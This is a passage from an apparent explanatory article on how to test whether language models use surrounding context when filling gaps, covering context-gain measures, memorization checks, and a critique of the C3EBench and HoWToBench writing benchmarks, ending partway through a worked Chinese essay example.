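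The tester can also use marks or accuracy for word blanks when probabilities are unavailable, as with the many commercial chatbots that return only text. If a model reasons before it answers, its probabilities can mislead, because the reasoning may have made "bicycle" almost certain by the time the model writes it. The tester can instead ask for each blank many times and estimate the probability of the right word from how often it appears, as with human readers. If the right word never appears with the reduced context, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so a difference in accuracy is safer.

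### Removing context from current infilling models

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting* (Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with two Google models of the same size, Gemma 4, which writes from left to right, and DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model. The researchers removed one sentence near the middle of each of 249 chest X-ray reports and had each model restore it, once with the text on both sides and once with only the text before. They measured the word overlap between each answer and the original, and a model judged whether the two meant the same thing.

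| Model | Measure | Text before only | Both sides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Shared words | 0.211 | 0.320 | +0.11 |
| DiffusionGemma | Same meaning | 0.157 | 0.285 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 4 | Shared words | 0.244 | 0.275 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 4 | Same meaning | 0.273 | 0.257 | −0.02 |

Neither of Gemma 4's score changes was statistically significant, although its prompt included the text after the gap. Van Puyvelde and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model uses this text far better than Gemma 4 does. The diffusion model's gain is clearly larger, but it started from lower scores and ended only slightly ahead when given the text on both sides of the gap.

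Both models also failed to restore the meaning in more than 70% of cases. Sentences in an X-ray report often record separate observations, so many of the missing ones probably could not be recovered from the text around them. Blanks like these cannot test whether a model uses the context. The result for Gemma 4 also comes from one kind of document and one way of prompting, so it is weak evidence that left-to-right models in general ignore the text after a gap.

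Researchers can also estimate how much a model relies on each word without removing any. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) had a small diffusion model write the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories, and calculated how strongly each word in a story influenced the model towards the sentence it was writing. Text on both sides of the gap influenced the model. The words right beside the gap had the strongest influence, and the text before it had more than the text after.

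The model's sentences were poor, with a ROUGE-1 score of about 12 out of 100. Averaged over the whole writing process, reliance on the context was unrelated to the score, and the two were linked only in the later rounds. A model can rely heavily on the context and still misread it, so the context gain counts only movement towards a good answer. Aswal and Hudelot treat their method as a first check that takes little computation and recommend confirming its results by experiment.

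### Text that the model reads but underrates

Comparing predictions from full and short contexts can also show that a model used the evidence but gave it too little weight. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) gives an example in which a woman introduces herself as Natasha and the other speaker soon asks for her name again. After "My name is", the model gives "Natasha" a probability of 1.7% with the whole conversation and 0.0042% with only the most recent words. The full conversation raises the log-probability of "Natasha" by 8.7 bits, yet the model's first choice is still "Alex", at 1.9%.

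Their remedy, coherence boosting, raises the words that the longer context favours. In this example it adds half of the context gain to the logarithm of the probability:

$$\log \text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{full}) + \frac{1}{2}\Big[\log P(w \mid \text{full}) - \log P(w \mid \text{short})\Big]$$

After the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, "Natasha" rises to 20.5% and "Alex" to only 2.2%.

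Whitammer and colleagues then tried this on *LAMBADA*, whose blanks people can fill from the whole passage but not from its last sentence alone. They chose the strength of the correction and the length of the short context on one set of passages and tested them on another. The accuracy of the GPT-2 version with about 350 million parameters rose from 57.3% to 73.5% without further training. Its probabilities had already contained the information it needed, but the last dozen or so tokens had outweighed it.

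Every model did best with some correction of this kind. The smallest GPT-2 needed the strongest correction and GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters the weakest, so larger models made better use of distant text. Today's best models are far better than these and may need little or no correction. The method still works as a test on any model whose probabilities are available. If subtracting the short context makes the answers more accurate, the model was underusing the article.

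Few words in ordinary text are much easier to predict with distant context. In a sample of human-written web pages, a larger version of GPT-2 gave only 4% of tokens both a probability of at least 20% with the full context and a probability below 5% with just the last 20 tokens. A score averaged over all words will therefore change little if a model fails to use distant text.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, built a measure called LongPPL to solve this problem. It is the perplexity over only the tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, a strong model predicts every token of a document twice, once with the full context and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if it passes two tests:

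- The full context raises its logarithm by more than 2 nats, which multiplies its probability by at least 7.4.
- Its probability with the full context is above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard to guess.

In long government reports, fewer than one token in ten passed the first test. Fang and colleagues also tried both tests on a task where a model looks up a number in a long list, so they knew which tokens were the answers. The first test alone separated answers from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and the two together reached 98.2%.

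They then compared models' perplexity with their scores on *LongBench*, a collection of tasks with long texts. Lower perplexity is better, so a good measure should have a strong negative correlation with those scores. The correlation was −0.11 for ordinary perplexity and −0.96 for LongPPL. On two other tests of long-text ability, LongPPL's correlations were −0.86 and −0.84, while those for ordinary perplexity were positive.

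The measure stopped distinguishing good models from bad ones when each model chose the tokens it was scored on, probably because a model that rarely uses distant text picks only the few places where it does. The same problem applies to blanks, so a tester who filters them with a language model should use a different model from the one being tested.

LongPPL is less suited to short articles. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that, on short texts, LongPPL had a correlation of about 0.6 with the results, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) warns that LongPPL can vary wildly on texts with fewer than ten qualifying tokens. For a 400-word article, it makes more sense to use the sentence around the blank as the short context and average over many blanks.

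### Context against what the model already knows

A model that has strong expectations about a subject may resist what an article says about it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure this with a persuasion score, which captures how far a text moves the model's answers to a question *q*:

$$\text{persuasion} = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text}, q)\,\log \frac{P(a \mid \text{text}, q)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

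The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The score is zero if the text leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they shift. Averaging it over many texts about the same person or place gives the susceptibility score, which is low when the texts barely change the model's answer probabilities.

Unlike the context gain, the persuasion score doesn't measure whether the answers improve, so a text that moved a model from "bicycle" to "car" would also score well. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a version that measures movement towards a chosen answer. This version suits a blank-filling test better, because the tester knows which answer the text supports.

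Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital or official language is. For each kind, they used 50 real names and 50 invented ones, and put short statements before the questions. Some statements mentioned the name in the question, and others mentioned only other names. When the model with 6.9 billion parameters had to supply an answer, the statements influenced it significantly more for invented names than for real ones in 73 of the 122 kinds. For yes-or-no questions, this was true of 61 kinds. Larger models generally showed a bigger difference between real and invented names.

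This supports replacing famous names in a test article with invented ones, but the benefit depends on the kind of question. For the other kinds, Du and colleagues suspect that the model knew little about the real names either. Susceptibility was also only weakly related to how often a name appeared near its answer in the training text (correlation −0.23).

### Names that no reader could restore

In the experiments of Du and colleagues, models fall back on general knowledge. A model may also have memorized the passage itself. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested for this with passages from which readers can't work out the missing word. They drew 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained only one name, a person's, which they removed. They told the model that it had seen the passage in training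 and had to guess the name.

In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator sits down for an interview and silently curses someone "for not providing me with a brief biography". GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name, Kate. One of the researchers tried the same test without looking anything up and got nothing right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%.

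GPT-4 restored 98% of the names from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first *Harry Potter* book and 57% from *1984*. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923, but only about 2% on novels by Black authors, including prize winners, and on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. A high score does not always mean the model can recite the passage. If one character dominates a book, the model may only need to recognise the book and name that character.

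Memory of popular books also affected the models' answers on passages from other books. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrong on a third group of books, they were nearly four times as likely to give a name from a book they knew well as one from a book they hardly knew. A model can therefore fill a blank in an unfamiliar article with something from a familiar one.

The *OWL* test by Srivastava and colleagues also hides names in novels, and it extends the method to several languages. They found that models could recall some content from new translations, which could not have been in the training data. Translating a well-known English article into Chinese therefore does not ensure that a model fills the blanks from the context.

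The name cloze also shows a limit of the context gain, which can be large even when the passage contains no clue to the answer. GPT-4 could not have known that the answer was Kate without the passage, but with it the model could recall the book from its training data and fill in the name. A tester needs separate checks for memory to rule this out.

### Testing for a memorised article

A simple check is to include a few blanks that nobody could fill from the rest of the article, like the captain's "1998" in the ferry report. A model that fills several of them correctly was almost certainly trained on the article or another account of the same events. Failing doesn't rule this out, because the model may have learned the article's main points without the details.

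Another check is to search the web for exact ten-word strings from the article. Chang and colleagues did this for ten passages per book. For novels from before 1928, the number of Google results correlated at 0.74 with GPT-4's score. For later novels the correlation was 0.37, partly because fewer copies of copyrighted books are online. Finding no copies makes it less likely that the model has seen the article, but its training data may include text that search engines do not show.

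Unpublished text is even safer, if it really is unpublished. *LAMBADA* was built from a collection of novels supposedly by unpublished authors, but Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Outlander* and *The Lost Symbol* in it. BERT, which was trained on the collection, restored 13% of the names from *Fifty Shades of Grey* and almost none from the other books.

Text behind a paywall may still end up in a model's training data. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised text from 34 technical books, including paywalled parts. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the paywalled parts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was small and the uncertainty was wide, and two other OpenAI models did not recognise the text.

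A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing new articles or using ones published after the model finished training. Recent news articles can still repeat facts that were public earlier, and once the tester puts an article online, later models may train on it. Articles written by another language model may also be unusually easy to predict.

Altering the article catches more answers that come from memory, as long as the change also alters the correct answer. In the ferry report, the tester can replace "sixty passengers" with "forty-eight". The captain then needs four trips, and a model that answers "five" is probably answering from memory of the original. The altered article may still trigger recall of the original, but the original answer is now wrong, so the tester can detect it.

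Changing only the names is a weaker test, because a model may recognise the plot of a famous novel under any names, and changing Marta's name does not change her story. Changing facts has drawbacks too. A changed fact can contradict common knowledge, as in the story where Ireland is governed from Rome, or another sentence that the tester forgot to change. A model that then gives the ordinary answer may have read the article and treated the changed fact as an error. Opinion pieces also contain few facts that would change the answer if altered.

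The last check compares the model's text with the original. A long run of identical words suggests that the model memorized the article, unless the wording is so formulaic that anyone would write it, such as "Serve and enjoy" at the end of a recipe. The comparison misses a memorized story retold in new words. Since each of these checks misses something, a tester who suspects memorization should combine at least two, ideally an altered article and some blanks that cannot be recovered from the context.

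### Equal scores, different gains

Suppose that two models each fill the same 100 single-word blanks, taken from published articles. The numbers of right answers, again invented, might be:

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 80 | 80 |
| Nearest sentence only | 31 | 75 |
| Another article's context | 30 | 74 |
| No context | 1 | 1 |
| Gain over nearest sentence | 49 | 5 |
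| Full context with altered facts | 76 | 28 |

Models A and B score the same when they see the full articles. When they see only the sentence with the blank, Model A loses most of its right answers, so it was using the rest of the article, while Model B loses almost none. Model A filled only 31 blanks from the single sentence, so the blanks cannot all be easy to fill that way, and Model B must have had some other source of information.

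The last row suggests that Model B was relying on memory. For that version, the tester changed the clues so that every blank had a new right answer. Model A followed the changes, but Model B got only 28 right. If most of Model B's wrong answers were the words from the published articles, it was relying on memory. If it had kept most of its 80 points, memory could not explain its small gain, and the tester would have to look for cues to the new answers in the sentences containing the blanks.

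## Filling a gap compared with writing from an instruction

Most tests of how well language models write give the model an instruction, such as "write a 500-word speech for a retiring head teacher", rather than a text with a blank, and mark the whole response. *WritingBench* (2025) splits six broad fields, including law, finance and advertising, into 100 narrower ones. For each, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up requests that a real user might send. *EssayBench*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, has models write Chinese essays in several genres from a prompt, as students often do in school.

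When a model writes from an instruction alone, it has no surrounding text to fit. If models do well at this but badly at filling gaps, they may be better at following instructions than at working out from an article what belongs in it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *RAVEL* after testing models on both kinds of task with professional texts. Their test, C3EBench, is named after its four tasks: Cloze (filling gaps), Edit, Expand and End2End (writing from an instruction). The paper also presents a set-up, itself called RAVEL, in which a model plans, drafts and revises a text over many steps. This set-up uses only the End2End items, so its results don't show how well models fill gaps.

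### Four tasks from finished texts

C3EBench has 1,258 items.

| Task | What the model gets | What it writes | Chinese items | English items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | An article with a passage missing | The missing passage | 200 | 150 |
| Edit | A draft passage and a critique of it | A better version | 200 | 110 |
| Expand | An instruction and an outline | A whole text | 200 | 99 |
| End2End | An instruction only | A whole text | 200 | 99 |

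Feng and colleagues derived the tasks from finished texts, such as stories, essays, speeches, reports and contracts. Claude scored each text from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those below 4.

For Expand and End2End, a language model read the original text and wrote an instruction that would lead another model to reproduce it as closely as possible. One End2End item asks for an academic essay of about 1,300 words that compares autism with Williams syndrome. The instruction requires a separate section on each condition, covering its definition, causes, characteristics, diagnosis and treatment, which is most of the original essay's plan. In Expand, the model also gets an outline.

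The Edit items also reveal some of the original passage. A model writes a draft, and experts compare it with the original and write a critique that must not mention the original. In an item about health care in California, the experts ask for specific figures that appear in the original, such as the size of the budget deficit.

The Cloze instruction contains no such help. It tells the model to fill the marked blank in, say, an essay, consider the context and do it well. The model has to work out the passage's topic, length and style from the article.

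### Choosing the best passage

For the Cloze items, Feng and colleagues had a language model pick each text's "golden segment", the passage with the best writing. It had to be unbroken, make up 20% to 50% of the text, and matter to the argument or plot. They told the model to look for sophisticated vocabulary, striking imagery, unusual rhetorical devices or unexpected turns in the story.

This is a poor way to find blanks that a reader could fill, although it is a good way to find fine prose. Suppose that Marta had bought a donkey instead of a bicycle and named it after the mayor who closed the bridge. An editor looking for the best passage in the story would choose that one, but no reader could restore it, because an unexpected turn is by definition hard to infer from the rest of the text. Feng and colleagues say that their blanks call for deduction from the context, but they don't describe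 having readers screen them, as was done for *LAMBADA*.

A shortened English example in the paper, from an article about Turkle's book *Alone Together*, shows the difficulty. The text before the gap discusses technology, the desire for companionship and wasted time, and the text after it starts by calling technology a revolution. A reader could infer that the missing passage is about people using technology for company. But the original passage also mentions utopia, Facebook and dating sites, and another writer could easily have chosen other examples.

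The reference passage doesn't look good enough to be a gold standard either. It opens "Human beings are social creatures. As such, socializing is a common phenomenon." If many of the references are like this, a strong model should match them easily.

Not all the items follow the rule that a blank must take out at least 20% of the text. The average Chinese blank has 422 characters and the average context has 2,037, so the blanks make up only 17% of the Chinese texts taken together.

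Experts then compared each original with texts that GPT-4o, GLM-4.5-plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the same task, without knowing which was which. In 10.5% of cases they preferred a model's text, and it became the reference. This is useful for Cloze items, because the model wrote that reference from the context alone. In the other cases the experts preferred the original to all three models' texts, so the reference is by someone who knew the whole article.

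### The scores

Feng and colleagues ran 14 models, and GPT-5.2 marked the answers from 1 to 10. These are the scores of six of the models and the average of all 14:

| Model | Cloze | Edit | Expand | End2End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.53 | 7.50 | 7.89 | 7.37 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.44 | 7.42 | 7.79 | 7.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.60 | 7.67 | 7.49 | 7.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.99 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 7.71 |
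| GLM-4.7 | 2.62 | 5.43 | 7.25 | 7.17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.09 | 5.94 | 3.64 | 3.51 |
| Average of all 14 | 3.71 | 6.74 | 6.91 | 6.62 |

Qwen3-235B scored 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2 on Cloze, although Feng and colleagues name GPT-5.2 as the best. The difference is too small to matter, and GPT-5.2 graded its own answers. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best. Newer models appear to have no published C3EBench scores.

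Every model scored lowest on Cloze, and none reached 5. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of "a heavy reliance on explicit instruction scaffolding". They think models write well when given detailed instructions and struggle when they have few instructions and must rely on the context.

The End2End scores fit this reading badly. End2End instructions are also short, about 87 characters on average in Chinese, and they come with no other text. Expand adds a detailed outline, which raises scores by only 0.29 points on average. If models depended heavily on detailed instructions, removing the outline should lower their scores by more than that.

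Even a short End2End instruction gives the topic, audience and length, none of which the Cloze instruction gives. This is the best reason to expect Cloze to be harder. But before asking why models score three points lower on Cloze, it is worth checking whether a point means the same on both tasks.

### What a 6 means

The judge had different marking instructions for each task. These are the ones for Cloze and End2End:

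| Mark | In Cloze | In End2End |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Better than the reference | Exceptional creativity or depth |
| 6–7 | Equal to the reference or slightly better | Fully meets the instruction, in smooth prose |
| 4–5 | Correct in meaning but awkward | Follows the instruction superficially |
| 1–3 | Serious errors or breaks in logic | Serious language problems or the wrong format |

A fluent passage that does its job but is plainer than the professional's would get 6 or 7 as an answer to an End2End instruction. As an answer to a Cloze item, it would have to score below 6 because it is worse than the reference, and the next marks down are 5 and 4. Writing of the same quality can therefore lose one to three points from the change of task alone. The strongest models lost about three points.

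The other two tasks don't provide a common scale either. In Expand, 6 again means equal to the reference, but the judge gives 7 or 8 to any text that follows the outline accurately and has clear logic, which a text can do without being better than a professional's. The instructions for Edit list what the judge should look for, such as precise imagery and whether the new version addresses the critique, but don't define any of the marks.

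An average of 4.5 on Cloze means that the judge found the models' passages somewhat worse than the published ones, while an average of 7.4 on End2End means that the models did what the instruction asked and did it well. A model that is equally good at the two tasks could therefore get both scores.

Cloze also has no human baseline, because no one gave the same gaps to human writers who had not seen the originals. Such writers would know no more than the models about Facebook and dating sites, and many would probably score below 6 too.

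### What the human check covers

Feng and colleagues checked the judge against people. They chose 50 items from each task and nine models' answers to each item, and had 36 people with a background in writing rate the answers from 1 to 5. They then put the answers in pairs and counted how often the judge and the people preferred the same one. Guessing would give 50%. They also repeated the count after taking away parts of what the judge had to work with:

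| Task | Full judge | Without the marking instructions | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Edit | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Expand | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| End2End | 92% | 72% | 56% |

The full judge does well, though the sample is small. All the figures in the paper's version of this table are even numbers, which suggests that each is based on 50 pairs. In that case, the 88% for Cloze is 44 pairs out of 50, and the true rate could be from about 76% to 94%.

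The 88% agreement can't support a comparison between tasks, because each pair compares two answers to the same kind of task. If the judge took three points off every Cloze answer for no reason, it would still prefer the same answer in each pair, and the agreement would not change. The check shows that the judge can tell a better gap-filling answer from a worse one, but not that 4.5 on Cloze is a worse performance than 7.4 on End2End.

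For Cloze, the human raters' guidelines give the reference 4 out of 5 and give 3 to an answer that has no errors but is weaker than the reference. The average rating would therefore show whether the models' passages were sound but plainer or contained errors, but Feng and colleagues report only the agreement, not the average.

### An earlier test by the same team

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built by most of the same researchers, comes closer to a fair comparison. In each of its 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, the model fills a gap in an article, writes a text from detailed guidance, or writes one from a short instruction. The paper came out a month after the one on C3EBench, but the models in it are older.

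People made the blanks here by removing up to ten whole paragraphs from each article. The judging was also more uniform. Language models scored each answer on separate qualities, such as logic and language, and a formula combined the scores using weights that another model had set for that task. In every task, a score of 1–4 on a quality means worse than the reference, 5–7 means comparable to it and 8–10 means better. The scoring is not identical across tasks, because whole texts are also scored on headings and layout, which a passage filling a gap does not need.

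| Model | Filling a gap | From detailed guidance | From a short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.60 | 5.61 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 6.15 | 6.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55 | 5.76 | 5.43 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 5.19 | 5.51 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| Average of all 10 | 5.55 | 5.51 | 5.29 |

On this scale, filling a gap was the hardest of the three tasks for only two of the ten models, GLM-4-Plus and Llama 3.3. The other eight did better at it than at writing from a short instruction. The researchers had designed it to be the easiest task because it gives the model the most text to work with.

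GPT-4o scored 6.60 at filling gaps in *HoWToBench*, while GPT-5.2, a much stronger model released a year later, scored 4.53 on C3EBench. At writing from a short instruction, GPT-4o scored 5.36 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.37. Models are unlikely to have become worse at filling gaps while improving so much at other tasks, so a difference in marking is the more likely cause. The C3EBench blanks may also have been harder, since a model chose at least some of the removed text for its brilliance.

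There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the older test. First, GPT-4o served as a judge, so its large lead at filling gaps could partly reflect a preference for its own writing. But it came only fourth on the other two tasks, which it would also have judged. Second, all the gap-filling items come from creative genres such as fiction, essays and opinion pieces, while the other two tasks also include contracts, plans and official documents. Models scored low on contracts but high on letters, so it isn't clear whether this difference raises or lowers the averages.

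The two papers also have many figures in common. Both report that experts preferred a model's text to the original in 10.5% of cases, which in *HoWToBench* was 137 out of 1,302. Both used 36 raters, whose agreement was 0.71 by Cohen's kappa. Both print the same 25 counts of how many texts from each Chinese website got each quality mark. One paper says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the marks and the other says Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but two different models would not produce the same counts for more than 100,000 texts.

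The most likely explanation is that C3EBench reused material from the older project. The Chinese gap-filling items are almost the same size in both tests, with blanks averaging 431 and 422 characters. If some of the blanks in C3EBench are the ones people had chosen, that would explain why the Chinese ones break the length rule. It would also mean that C3EBench's human-check figures may describe answers from older models, and that much of the three-point difference comes from the marking rather than the choice of passages.

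### How long the passage should be

Filling a gap in *HoWToBench* was difficult partly because the model wasn't told how much text was missing, which has little to do with understanding the article. The instructions for writing whole texts gave an approximate length. Longer answers tended to get higher marks on the gap-filling items, with a correlation of 0.38, but slightly lower marks on whole texts.

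A model that writes three good sentences where the author wrote four paragraphs has left out most of the passage, and a judge who can see the reference will notice. Length may also reflect other things, since a model that reasons more may also write more. A tester could check whether length itself affects the scores by adding "about 400 characters" to the Cloze instruction. If the scores rose a lot, the models had understood the article better than their original scores suggest.

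The marks for filling gaps had almost no correlation with the amount of surrounding text (−0.01). The models may still have used the context, because a longer article may also be harder to follow.

More detailed guidance did not help either. For texts written from guidance, marks fell as the guidance got longer, with a correlation of −0.44. This may not contradict the idea that models do best when everything is spelled out, because contracts, plans and other practical documents have longer guidance than stories, and models scored badly on several of them for whatever reason.

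### The case for gaps

The scores do not show that models are worse at filling gaps than at writing from an instruction. Feng and colleagues still have a point about the task, because filling a gap has several requirements that writing from an instruction does not.

When the whole sentence about the van is missing from Marta's story, the model has to work out from the closed bridge and the sore knees that she replaces her van with a bicycle. It also has to keep the story in the third person and the past tense, and leave out that the customers are happy again, because that is in the next sentence. An instruction to write the missing sentence would have to include something like "Marta replaces her van with a bicycle", which would leave the model little to work out.

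Under the raters' guidelines for gap-filling, an answer that changes the narrator, contradicts a fact in the article or repeats what the article says elsewhere must score below 3 out of 5, however well written it is. Most of these errors are impossible in a text written from an instruction, because there are no facts or narrator to contradict until the model invents them.

The text around a gap also gives the judge more information. When Feng and colleagues removed the reference, the judge still agreed with people on 72% of the Cloze pairs, but on only 56% of the End2End pairs, barely above chance. Without a reference, a judge can still check whether a passage fits the article, but if it has only a short instruction and both texts follow it, it has to rely on taste.

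Word overlap also matches human ratings more closely for gap-filling than for writing from an instruction. In *HoWToBench*, people rated nine models' answers to 221 of the tasks, and the researchers compared each model's average rating with its average score on other measures. One was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.87 for gap-filling, the same as for the team's own model judge. It was 0.46 for texts written from a short instruction and 0.06 for texts written from guidance. A trial with 17 English tasks gave a similar pattern.

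Hossain and colleagues found almost no relation between word overlap and quality, but they compared individual answers. The figures here are averages over dozens of answers for each of only nine models, which removes much of the noise. The raters also had the reference as their standard and may have favoured answers that resembled it. Even so, the difference between the tasks suggests that the context limits what a good answer can contain, whereas good texts written from an instruction can have little in common.

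The C3EBench scores give some evidence that filling gaps is a separate skill, even if the same mark means different things in different tasks. If two tasks test the same ability, models that are good at one should be good at the other. Across the 14 models, End2End scores have a correlation of 0.99 with Expand scores but only 0.70 with Cloze scores. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first at End2End and eighth at Cloze.

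Most of this difference comes from two models with strange results. GLM-4.7 did about as well as its rivals at writing whole texts but scored 2.62 on Cloze, below the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Perhaps it often failed to follow the instruction and wrote out the whole article or added comments. Llama 3.1 405B scored two points below the 8-billion-parameter version at writing whole texts, which looks like a fault in the set-up. Without these two models, the correlation between Cloze and End2End is 0.92. Strong models are better than weak ones at both tasks, and there is only a faint sign in the scores that filling gaps is a separate skill.

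### What each kind of task misses

Writing from an instruction doesn't test whether a model can use a text that someone else wrote, and missing content tends to go unnoticed. *HoWToBench* deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences from each of 50 texts written by models. A judge that wrote its own criteria for each text, as in *WritingBench*, lowered its average mark by only 0.06 out of 10. It raised the mark by 0.82 when the texts were turned into poems, which nobody had asked for. *HoWToBench*'s own judge, which had fixed criteria and a reference, lowered the mark by 0.36 for the deletions and 0.62 for the poems.

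The same thing can't easily happen with a gap. If the sentence in which Marta buys her bicycle is missing, the omission is obvious because the reader no longer knows why her knees hurt.

Filling a gap does not test whether a model can plan an article, order an argument or write an opening and an ending, because the author has already done this. A model could fill every gap in a collection of speeches and still write a badly organized speech of its own. Gap-filling also puts more weight on one writer's choices, such as the mention of dating sites in the passage about Turkle's book.

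Memorization also affects the two kinds of task differently. Some of the English texts in C3EBench come from a website of famous American speeches, which models have almost certainly seen in training. If a model has memorized a speech, the exact words around a gap are enough for it to reproduce the missing part, while an instruction to write a speech on the same subject is a much weaker cue. A reproduced passage would match the reference and score at least 6, so the low Cloze scores suggest that models did not do this often, though they don't rule it out for the famous texts.

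To test the original claim, that models do badly when the instruction says little and the context has to guide them, models would have to fill the same gap under three conditions. In the first, as now, they would get the article and only an instruction to fill the blank. In the second, they would also get a two-sentence summary of the missing passage and its length. In the third, they would get the summary without the article. The judge would use the same marking instructions throughout, and a few human writers would complete the same items.

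If the summary raised models' marks by a point or two, models would be poor at working out what belongs in a gap, unless human writers gained as much from it, in which case the blanks would not be recoverable. If models' answers were as good with the summary alone as with both the summary and the article, the models would not be using the article even when they knew what to write.

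## A Chinese argumentative essay, worked through

Feng and colleagues print one Chinese Cloze item from C3EBench in full, with an English translation. It shows what a model has to do at each blank, which the benchmark's average scores don't. The item doesn't show how well models do on argumentative essays, because the paper gives no model's answer to it and no separate score for the Chinese items or for such essays.

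### The essay and the missing passage

The item is labelled "argumentative essay". C3EBench's argumentative texts come from Zhejiang Publicity (浙江宣传), an outlet where professional journalists write commentary for online readers. When Claude graded the source texts, it gave the top mark to 86 of the 1,083 from this outlet (8%), compared with at most 1.3% of the texts from any other Chinese source. Feng and colleagues do not say where this essay comes from. Its long passage praising Zhejiang province would suit the outlet but does not prove that the essay was published there.

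The essay is about why China needs innovation. It opens with record-breaking projects, such as the Baihetan dam and the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macau Bridge, which the writer attributes to technology that China developed itself. The first of four numbered parts describes how Western countries grew strong through innovation, gives the rise in Chinese research spending from 1.03 trillion yuan in 2012 to 2.79 trillion in 2021, and ends with Chinese people's pride in spaceflight and deep-sea dives.

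In the translation, the blank opens the second part. The next sentence is 这样的故事还有不少 ("There are many more stories like this"). The writer then describes how other countries have China by the throat (卡脖子) in key technologies, how the trade dispute with the United States exposed China's lack of chips, and how Western countries are trying to keep China at the lower end of the industrial chain. The third part presents Zhejiang as a model, and the fourth gives advice, starting with self-reliance.

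The missing passage begins with the general claim that innovation is the central field of competition between great powers, followed by a story. Around 1960, foreign sellers asked for three kilograms of gold, or the price of six tons of shrimp, for a precision machine tool bearing of the same weight as the gold. China stopped importing such bearings only after it learned to make them.

The writer concludes from this that nobody can beg for or buy key technologies, so a country has to control them itself to be secure. The writer also concludes that the world economy has a centre, where rich countries own the advanced industries, and a periphery, where poor countries supply raw materials and cheap labour.

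The passage contains about 320 of the essay's roughly 2,700 characters, or 12%, although the rule for choosing Cloze passages required at least 20%.

### What a reader could infer

Underlining the clues in the rest of the essay gives this result:

| Part of the original passage | Clue elsewhere in the essay | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation decides a country's place in the world | The writer says so after the blank and again in part four | Yes |
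| A story belongs here | "There are many more stories like this" | Yes |
| The story is about dependence on foreign suppliers | The next sentence, about the grip on China's throat | Yes |
| China ends the dependence by its own efforts | The theme of the whole essay | Probably |
| The bearing, the date, the gold and the shrimp | None | No |
| Nobody can beg for or buy key technologies | The advice on self-reliance in part four | Yes |
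| The world economy has a centre and a periphery | The remark about the lower end of the industrial chain | Only the general idea |

The most useful clue is the sentence right after the blank, which makes no sense unless the missing passage contains a story. In the original, the two lessons come between the story and that sentence, so a model that ended its passage with the story would lead into the sentence more smoothly than the writer did.

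The clue to the first lesson is much further away, about 1,200 characters after the blank. There the writer says, in almost the same words as the missing passage, that innovation affects national security and that China must hold its technology in its own hands. A model that picked up this clue would be using distant context.

But it could also have found the lesson without using the essay's text. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), Xi Jinping told engineers at the Three Gorges dam in 2018 that a country cannot get core technology by begging for it. Commentaries on innovation repeat such phrases for years. The essay's line that planning for innovation means planning for the future is almost the same as one in a commentary on the news site Zhejiang Online (2015). A model trained on this genre can produce the general claim and the first lesson from the word "innovation" alone.

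The details of the story are different, because a model could supply the three-kilogram bearing and the six tons of shrimp only if it knew them from its training data. Even then, it might not have seen this essay, since the writer calls the story a classic and other people have presumably told it too.

A careful reader can also work out roughly when the essay was written. It quotes Xi's *党的二十大报告双语全文* (2022), his report to the Communist Party's 20th congress, delivered on 16 October 2022. It also describes the Baihetan dam as still under construction, and all the dam's generating units were running by 20 December 2022, according to Zhang's short account of the project, *金沙江白鹤滩水电站工程*. The essay was therefore almost certainly written in late 2022. A true story about a chip from 2024 would be out of place, but a model with more recent knowledge could easily include one.

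### Three ways to fill the blank

Here are three short fills in English. The first is general and makes no factual claim that anyone could check:

> Innovation decides which countries lead and which follow. A country that depends on others for key technologies can lose them at any time. It is safe only when it holds them in its own hands.

The second tells an invented story:

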